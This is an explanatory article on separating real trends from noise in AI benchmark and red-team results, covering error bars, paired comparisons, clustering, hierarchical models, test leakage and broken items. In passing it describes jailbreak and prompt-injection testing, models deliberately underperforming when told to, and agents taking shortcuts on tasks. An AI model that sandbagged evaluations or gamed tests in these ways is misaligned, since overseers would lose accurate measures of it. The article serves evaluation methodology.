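# Telling trends from noise in AI benchmark and red-team results

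## What benchmark and red-team results measure, and what a trend claim says

Researchers evaluate AI models mainly through benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that allows models to be compared. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully or break its safeguards. Red-teaming results are usually summarized as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of targeted goals, that count as successful. AI companies publish benchmark and red-team results when they release a model, often in documents called system cards, and government institutes and independent groups publish their own. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at their release.

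Companies, governments and forecasters also compare the results over time to judge whether AI systems are becoming more capable or more dangerous, and how quickly. But the results come from different tests, run on different dates with different methods, so a gap between two numbers can come from the models, the tests or chance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Claude Opus 4.8, describes a test in which a model runs a social media campaign in a simulated environment to depress turnout for a political candidate. Opus 4.8 scored 21.0 points out of 32 and Opus 5 scored 23.5. Anthropic also tested both models against prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for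 Opus 5. The newer model is better at a harmful task but harder to hijack, so it is unclear what, if anything, has risen.

### How a benchmark produces a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

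To produce a score, the evaluator first settles the elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort used to draw out what the model can do. The evaluator then runs the model on every item, often more than once, applies the metric to each output and averages the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government testing, generally uses ten runs per task.

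Elicitation alone can change a score substantially. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists four scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The model scored 22% in its plain setting, 47% when allowed about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before answering, 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. The choice of test items matters at least as much. In the same data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock competition. A score therefore describes how a model performed on a particular test in a particular set-up, and "good at mathematics" is an inference from it.

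The items are one weak point in that inference. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a much larger set, which is what the evaluator wants to know about. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3% took their items only from readily accessible data. For instance, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

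The phenomenon itself is the other weak point. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they could a person's height. Benchmark scores are indicators of it, some better than others.

### How red-teaming produces a result

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how testers measure jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request. The tester takes a list of harmful requests and alters them with an attack method, such as adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". The tester then sends the altered requests to the target system under particular settings. A judge, which may be a person, another model or a simple program that searches for certain words, marks each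 response as a success or a failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of successes, and it depends on the requests, the attack, the settings and the judge as well as on the model.

Anthropic's prompt-injection figures were produced in a similar way. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. After removing duplicates, the evaluators selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well from one model to another, and Anthropic ran them against its own models without additional safeguards. The result also depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, the success probability fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, a much smaller drop in percentage points than with 15 attempts.

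A fixed list of attacks with a scoring rule is a benchmark and has a benchmark's limits. Anthropic warns that a model may do well against established attack patterns but remain vulnerable to new ones, so the company also uses attackers that adapt.

Much red-teaming doesn't produce a failure rate. A tester who finds one way to extract dangerous instructions shows that the failure exists but learns little about how common it is. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. A success rate would hardly distinguish those systems, so the institute also reports how much effort the attacks took. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one and more than 7 hours to break the other.

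### Capability, tendency, safeguard strength and risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to draw it out. Tendency is what the model does by default in a given situation. Safeguard strength is how well protections hold when someone tries to defeat them, whether they are trained into the model or applied as separate filters.

Anthropic's influence-campaign test measures capability. The released model refuses the task, so Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version with reduced harmlessness training. Another test, in which Anthropic gave its coding assistant 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, ten times each and counted refusals, comes closer to measuring tendency. The prompt-injection result measures safeguard strength, but only the resistance trained into the model itself.

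| Property | Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Simulated influence campaign, helpful-only version, points out of 32 | 21.0 | 23.5 |
| Tendency | Malicious coding requests refused | 89.42% | 89.00% |
| Safeguard strength | Chance that a prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |

Tendency and safeguard strength overlap, since training a model to refuse is also a safeguard. The tests differ in whether they involve an adversary.

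A model can also be able to do something without tending to do it. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can deliberately underperform on a test when told to, but in work on models released up to October 2025, it had not detected any doing so unprompted. If models did start to underperform unprompted, their capability scores would be too low.

The institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and how well it is defended. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard capability benchmark, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes safeguard strength mostly to the effort that developers put into defences. Anthropic has sold the same capability with two levels of protection. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable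 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. It depends on the three properties above and on who uses the model, for what, and with what defences around it. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because a jailbroken model that complies with a request for a weapon recipe may give a wrong recipe or one that a novice could not follow. A test score also cannot settle whether giving the looser model to vetted users is more or less dangerous than giving the stricter one to everybody.

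Risk ratings can also change for reasons that capability scores and ASRs don't capture. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 showed the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released, and Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on the prompt-injection benchmark. In the same document, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk, which is the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions rather than from misuse, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to its own greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

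### Level, rate and acceleration

Someone who says AI "is improving fast" may be making claims about level, rate and acceleration all at once. The level is how high a measure is at a given date, the rate is how fast it is rising, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, as a short invented series can show.

Suppose five models, released six months apart, score 20, 26, 31, 38 and 47 on the same benchmark, and each score could be wrong by up to 4 points in either direction. The lower rows of the table give three possible sequences of true scores.

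| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | Largest gap from observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 20 | 26 | 31 | 38 | 47 | – |
| Steady: 6.75 points per half-year | 18.75 | 25.5 | 32.25 | 39 | 45.75 | 1.25 |
| Doubling: 4 points, then 8 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 38 | 46 | 2 |
| Slowing: 8 points, then 6 | 17 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 45 | 3 |

The level has certainly risen, because the newest model would still be ahead by a point even if its score were 4 points too high and the previous one 4 points too low. The rate is positive too, since the gain over the two years is between 19 and 35 points. But a doubling of the rate, a constant rate and a slowdown all fit every observation to within 4 points, so we can't determine from the data which one occurred.

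More precise scores would help only if they were much more precise. The last model would still score higher than the first even if each score were off by 13 points. But the apparent speed-up disappears once scores can be off by 1.25 points, because a straight line then fits every score within that margin.

Whether there is a speed-up also depends on the scale. The last step is larger than the first in points (9 versus 6) but smaller in percentage growth (about 24% versus 30%), so the speed-up disappears on the percentage scale even before accounting for error.

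METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In early 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. He accepted that the new model was better than its predecessors, but considered it unknown whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. He seems right about the acceleration, but this measure alone may not quite show that the model was better than all its predecessors. The interval's lower bound of 5 hours is well above the 3 hours estimated for GPT-5, from August 2025, but a little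 below the roughly 6 hours estimated for GPT-5.2.

Anyone claiming a trend also needs to specify which models it covers. A frontier trend includes only models that set a new best score, so it can never fall. For safeguards, there is no equally obvious rule for choosing which systems to include. The UK AI Security Institute says that progress in safeguards can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured, and the jump it reports from 10 minutes to 7 hours compares only two systems.

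### What an observed score consists of

The 4 points of error in the invented series stood for everything that can separate a published number from the truth. It helps to split them up:

observed score = true value + sampling error + systematic error at that time

The true value is the model's average score over every item that could have been in the test, under the stated set-up and with faultless scoring. Sampling error is how much the score would vary if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with new items or new runs. Systematic error pushes the score in one direction, and repeating the evaluation does not remove it. For example, a judge can count too many harmless answers as harmful.

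Chouldechova and colleagues treat sampling variation as a problem of reliability and systematic mismeasurement as a problem of validity. Validity is their main concern because confidence intervals and significance tests do not address it. They add that an evaluator can measure the wrong thing perfectly. For example, an evaluator who defined undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" could measure it without error and learn nothing about safety.

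A systematic error distorts a trend only if the error changes over time. If a test's scores are 5 points too high at every date, the level is wrong but the rate of change is right. If the error grows by 1 point every half-year, the measured rate is 1 point per half-year too high, but the acceleration is still correct. An error that changes over time is called drift, and it can look like a trend. Drift that begins partway through a series can look like acceleration.

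In the invented series, the average gain was 5.5 points per half-year in the first year and 8 in the second. An error that stayed at zero for the first year and then grew by 2.5 points per half-year would produce this whole difference even if the true rate were constant. Adding more items to the benchmark would reduce the sampling error but would not remove this false speed-up.

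## Sampling error in one result and in a comparison

Sampling error comes from luck in which items the test contains and in how the model answers them on a given run. An evaluator can estimate the size of this error from the results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collects the standard methods for doing this, which other sciences have long used to plan and analyse experiments. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the items as a random draw from a very large pool of possible items and asks how much the score would change with a different draw.

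### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly drawn item correctly, which scores 1, and otherwise scores 0. Its average item score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

because an item score lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers on n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

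standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The evaluator doesn't know p, so they use the observed score instead. If model A answers 60% of 200 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. On a large test, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true value about 95% of the time. For model A, this interval runs from 53% to 67%.

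Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. In the invented series of five models, the last score is 47%, and measuring it with a 95% margin of error of 4 points would take about 600 items.

### Items and runs

If the model answers each item once, the formula covers both kinds of luck. Miller separates them:

variance of one answer = variance between items + average variance between runs on the same item

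In his example, the model's chance of success on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total comes from the runs. Running every item twice and averaging cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance between items remains.

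An evaluator who runs 200 items ten times has 2,000 answers, but the ten answers to each item are not independent. In Miller's example, treating all the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points, when the correct figure is 2.2. To correct this, the evaluator averages the runs on each item and then calculates the standard error across the 200 averages.

The opposite mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and report only how much the total varies. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each model gives the same answers every time, so repeated runs would show no variation. But a different set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5 points, so the second model's lead is very little evidence that it is better. Wang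 criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on the variation between runs alone.

The variation between runs is enough to calculate the interval if only the benchmark's own questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to be explicit about their statistical models. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators should distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark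 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims that AI is becoming more capable are almost always about generalized accuracy, so evaluators should use the wider interval, which also accounts for the choice of questions.

Some evaluators try to remove the variation between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Miller advises against this. In his true-or-false example, a model at the lowest temperature always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and more runs can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between items at 0.2, with about the same total. Lowering the temperature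 can also change the score. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller suggests recording the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the variation between runs without changing the model's behaviour.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model B scores 65% on the 200 items, 5 points more than model A. The standard error of B's score is about 3.4 points. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(3.46² + 3.37²), or about 4.8 points. The 95% interval for B's lead would run from −4.5 to +14.5 points, so B could be the weaker model.

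But both models answered the same items, and items that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If the test happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall and the difference changes much less. An evaluator can make use of this by calculating the difference on each item and taking the standard error of those differences. In terms of the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' item scores,

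variance of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.65 points.

The reason is that the models disagree on fewer items when their successes are positively correlated. If their successes were unrelated, only B would be right on about 52 items and only A on about 42, a total of about 94 disagreements. With a correlation of 0.7, those counts fall to about 19 and 9, a total of about 28. B is ahead by ten items in both cases, but ten is a much larger share of 28 disagreements than of 94.

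Even so, the interval for B's lead runs from −0.2 to +10.2 points, so the lead just misses significance at the usual 5% level. The assumed correlation of 0.7 may be too high. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of one model's score. That implies a correlation of about 0.5, which would give a standard error of 3.4 points here.

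Wang also found that once the evaluator pairs the items, the variation between runs usually exceeds the variation between items. Pairing cancels much of the luck in the choice of items but none of the luck in the runs, so extra runs help more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models scoring near 50% needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of evaluation.

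Some evaluators instead check whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated runs on small mathematics tests, recommends declaring a difference only when they don't overlap. This rule is much stricter than either the paired or the unpaired test. On the 200-item test it requires a gap of about 13 points, against 9.5 for the unpaired test and 5.2 for the paired test with a correlation of 0.7. A real gap of 8 points would therefore probably count as a difference under the paired test and as noise under the other two methods.

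A paired comparison requires both models' results on every item. Anyone comparing two companies' published totals can therefore usually make only an unpaired comparison, even if both companies ran the same benchmark.

### How many items a comparison needs

A test's power is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size if that difference exists. On 200 items, a two-sided 5% test would detect a true 5-point gap only about 18% of the time without pairing, and about 47% with pairing if the correlation is 0.7. A non-significant result from such a test is poor evidence that nothing changed.

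For 80% power, the required number of items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference on one item / gap²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Correlation between item scores | Standard error of the difference, 200 items | 95% interval for B's lead | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (treated as independent) | 4.8 points | −4.5 to +14.5 | about 1,470 |
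| 0.5 | 3.4 points | −1.7 to +11.7 | about 730 |
| 0.7 | 2.65 points | −0.2 to +10.2 | about 440 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 items, even with pairing and no variation between runs, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Few of the harder recent benchmarks have close to that many. More runs can partly make up for a shortage of items. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

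### Questions that come in groups

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Questions on the same passage therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

If the 200 items were five questions on each of 40 passages, and the correlation between answers on the same passage were 0.3, the variance of the score would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. Model A's standard error would rise from 3.5 to 5.1 points, as if the test had 91 independent items.

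A clustered standard error corrects for related questions by adding the observed correlations within each group to the ordinary variance. Miller calculated both the ordinary and clustered errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. On DROP, another reading test, it was 3.05 times as large, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

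Treating related questions as independent can change which model looks better. Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the MATH benchmark, and Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. A reader who counts wins would choose Dreadnought, but only Galleon's lead is significant. Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval could be noise because the benchmark has too few items. Its lead on MGSM would look significant if the 2,500 questions were independent, since the standard error would be about 1.2 points. Accounting for pairing and clustering raises the standard error to 1.7 points, so this lead could also be noise.

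Groups of related prompts can be harder to spot than questions that share a passage. A red-team set may contain many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray look for such groups by measuring how similar the prompts are, then account for them in a statistical model. They report that this reduced average error by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to attack. That wide range suggests the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark.

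### Small tests and near-perfect scores

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. On small tests, this approximation can be very inaccurate. A model that gets 19 of 20 items right would have an interval from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 20 items can't prove that the model is perfect. The interval also shrinks to a point when red-teamers record no failures.

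Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items from known true scores, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short.

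Two alternatives performed well. The Wilson interval includes every true score that would make the observed result unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that true score rather than the observed one. For the Bayesian interval, you treat all true scores as equally likely, update on the results and take the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. For 19 out of 20, both intervals run from about 76% to 99%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) generally prefers non-Bayesian methods, but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations for intervals counts in favour of Bayesian ones. For a simple proportion, the choice hardly matters. *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, by Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, also applies the Bayesian approach to red-team data, estimating how often models refuse the requests in JailBreakBench.

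Bowyer and colleagues warn against Miller's advice, but they disagree with Miller less than the warning suggests. For model A's 60% on 200 items, the Wilson interval runs from 53.1% to 66.5% and the ordinary one from 53.2% to 66.8%. The difference matters when a test has only a few dozen items or scores are close to 0% or 100%, and one or both are often true of frontier evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems, a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks, and FrontierMath, where some of the 23 subject categories have fewer than three problems. They also found that clustered standard errors give unreliable intervals on small tests, so Miller's correction needs a reasonably large number of groups.

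Once models have begun to solve some of the problems on a very small test, their results vary as they do on any other test, and the usual standards apply, even if the problems are hard. Wang accepts that in an extreme case, such as a model solving an important open problem, a sample of one would be enough, because nobody solves a problem that hard by luck.

### Partial pooling across items, tasks and models

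Evaluators often have only a few results on each of many tasks. Estimating each task's score separately gives very noisy estimates, while combining all the results hides real differences between tasks. As a compromise, a hierarchical model estimates how much the tasks really differ and pulls each task's score towards the common average, more strongly when the score is noisier. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and they call the pull towards the average shrinkage.

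A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model averages 60% across many tasks and the true task scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate for one task is then

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × average, where w = 10² / (10² + SE²)

On a task with 20 items, the standard error is about 11 points and w is 0.45, so an observed 80% becomes 69%. On a task with 500 items, w is 0.95 and 80% becomes 79%. A surprising result on a small test therefore has little effect on the estimate until there is more data. But if the model really has improved sharply on that task, the estimate will at first understate the improvement.

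The UK AI Security Institute developed a framework of this kind for testing AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluation may produce fewer than 20 results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the framework with three examples from two datasets.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The average over all items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains. Neither answer is wrong, but the first weights each domain by the number of items it happens to contain.

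Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional error bars were too narrow and could lead to overconfidence. Their comparison overstates the difference, because it sets their 95% intervals against standard errors, and a bar of one standard error on either side of a score is only about half as wide as a 95% interval. For the coding score, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. With more than a thousand items, the hierarchical model made almost no difference to the uncertainty.

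In the second example, which uses the same data, the framework and conventional tests both showed that GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark. The third example is the most useful, because its data come from the kind of test the framework was designed for. Four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, fitted these results better than one that did not. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every difficulty level, but it improved o1's only on easy and medium tasks.

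NIST's guidance recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to the HiBayES models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they gave scores similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. They require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. They also separate the variation between questions from the variation between runs. The AI models NIST tested averaged about 83% on both a table reasoning task and a logical fallacy task, but their answers to any given question were more consistent on the table task. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the score more on the fallacy task.

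Both approaches depend on what the evaluator assumes about how much tasks differ. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues assumed beforehand that the two domains would differ by a few percentage points. The domains differed by 37 points, and thousands of items were enough to override the assumption, but twenty would not have been. They also treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This seems unsafe, since a model with very little data has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other model's. It would be better to treat two models as equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points.

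### Many comparisons at once

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor, and an evaluator compares them on 40 independent benchmarks at the 5% level. Each comparison has a 95% chance of finding no significant difference. The chance that all 40 do so is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 87%. On average there will be two. The chance of at least one significant result that favors the new model is about 64%. A reader who sees only the benchmarks that a developer chose to highlight cannot correct for this without knowing how many the developer ran.

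A single benchmark can also involve many comparisons, since ten models make 45 pairs. If ten equally capable models took the 200-item test, with true scores of 60% and a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the highest score would be nearly 64% on average. A frontier trend, which keeps only record scores, therefore tends to pick out lucky results.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 benchmarks, each result must be significant at the 0.125% level, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But detecting the 5-point gap between models A and B with 80% power would then take about 930 items per benchmark instead of 440. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It suits an evaluator who wants to know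 which benchmark scores have changed and can tolerate a few mistakes.

To test whether the model has improved overall, it is better to average the 40 differences and make one comparison. With 200 items per benchmark and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of that average would be about 0.4 points.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical models need no separate correction because they estimate everything together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies when an evaluator can end a test early, likewise adjusts for the number of comparisons by pooling their results into one estimate. The protection against false positives comes from shrinkage. If none of the 40 benchmarks had really moved, the observed differences would vary about as much as expected from sampling error, and the model would pull them all towards a common value near zero. An evaluator who fitted the same model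 only to the benchmarks that appeared to move would lose that protection.

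## Errors that change over time and do not average out

A constant systematic error cancels when two scores are compared, but an error that changes over time biases the measured trend, and a larger test does not remove that bias. Suppose true scores on a benchmark rise by 2 points a year, and leaked test questions add another point each year. The measured rise is then 3 points a year. An evaluator who compares two models released four years apart, both scoring near 50% on 400 items, would typically get a 95% interval for the yearly rise of about 1.3 to 4.7 points, which contains the true value of 2. With 10,000 items, the interval would narrow to about 2.7 to 3.3 points and exclude the true value.

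Drift can also hide progress. Its main causes push trends in different directions, and several of them can affect the same benchmark at once.

### Test items that leak into training

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and most benchmarks are public. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents take shortcuts on machine-learning tasks, lists several ways for test items to get into training data. A developer may include the items themselves, a paraphrase that a search for exact matches would miss, or a dataset built from the benchmark. A given benchmark has usually had more chances to get into the training data of newer models, so leakage tends to make progress look faster than it is.

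SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's identifier.

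This shows that the models had seen the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, and the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The effect of leakage could therefore be as large as the whole recent gain. But earlier models may have solved many of the same tasks in the same way, in which case most of the error cancels when their scores are compared with GPT-5.2's. Checking this would require counting how many of the 31 tasks each earlier model solved.

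### Training for the kind of test

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, even if it contains no test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it can distort comparisons over time.

The researchers tested 56 openly available models and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Among models trained with equal computing power, the newer ones led by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems. They then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and the lead shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

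Leaked answers could in principle explain the original lead, so the researchers also tested the models on ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by which answer text it assigns the highest probability. The newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with the multiple-choice format is the better explanation.

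The adjustment cut to about a sixth the progress since November 2023 in what models achieve with a given amount of computing power. The study covers only models from 2022 to 2024 with at most 70 billion parameters, so this result can't be applied to all AI progress. Scores also still rose with computing power after the adjustment. Some of the gains the adjustment removes from the scores may reflect useful skills, such as multi-step arithmetic, though skill at multiple-choice questions has little value outside tests.

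### Faulty items

An item that rejects correct answers might seem to lower every score by the same amount. In fact it costs strong models more, because a weak model would probably have failed the item anyway. If a share f of the items is impossible to pass, and a model can solve a share p of the others, its score is

observed score = (1 − f) × p

When f is 16% and a model family improves from p = 50% to p = 90%, its measured score rises from 42% to about 76%. The 40-point gain appears as a 34-point gain, even though the benchmark has not changed.

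The 16% figure comes from the same SWE-bench Verified audit. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that it left out. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Progress on the benchmark was therefore bound to slow, whatever was happening to the models' real ability. A model that has memorized the hidden requirements can still pass a faulty task, so leakage may account for a growing share of the gains as scores approach the cap.

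OpenAI's audit could find only part of the problem because it looked at tasks that models fail. Tests that wrongly reject good solutions show up there, but tests that wrongly accept bad ones would mostly be among the tasks that models pass.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a group of engineers found 249.

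Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that checked too little and so could pass incomplete work. A model that passed all of those tasks but failed every other broken one could score at most about 75%. The best score was 5 points higher, so models were passing some tasks that should have been nearly impossible. The models may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements, or the engineers may have been too strict.

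We can still be fairly confident in the direction of the trend. Even if every broken task had gone from failed to passed, they would account for only 34 of the 57 points gained. At least 23 points came from tasks the engineers did not count as broken, although leakage could have contributed to those too.

Correcting errors in a benchmark can create a false trend. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would show a jump in June caused by the revision rather than by any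 change in the models.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Saturation can make progress look slower than it is, as on MMLU. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. OpenAI's later models scored only slightly higher, with 88.7% in 2024 (GPT-4o) and 90.2% in 2025 (GPT-4.1). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. The slowdown from 14 points a year to less than 2 mostly reflects the lack of room at the top.

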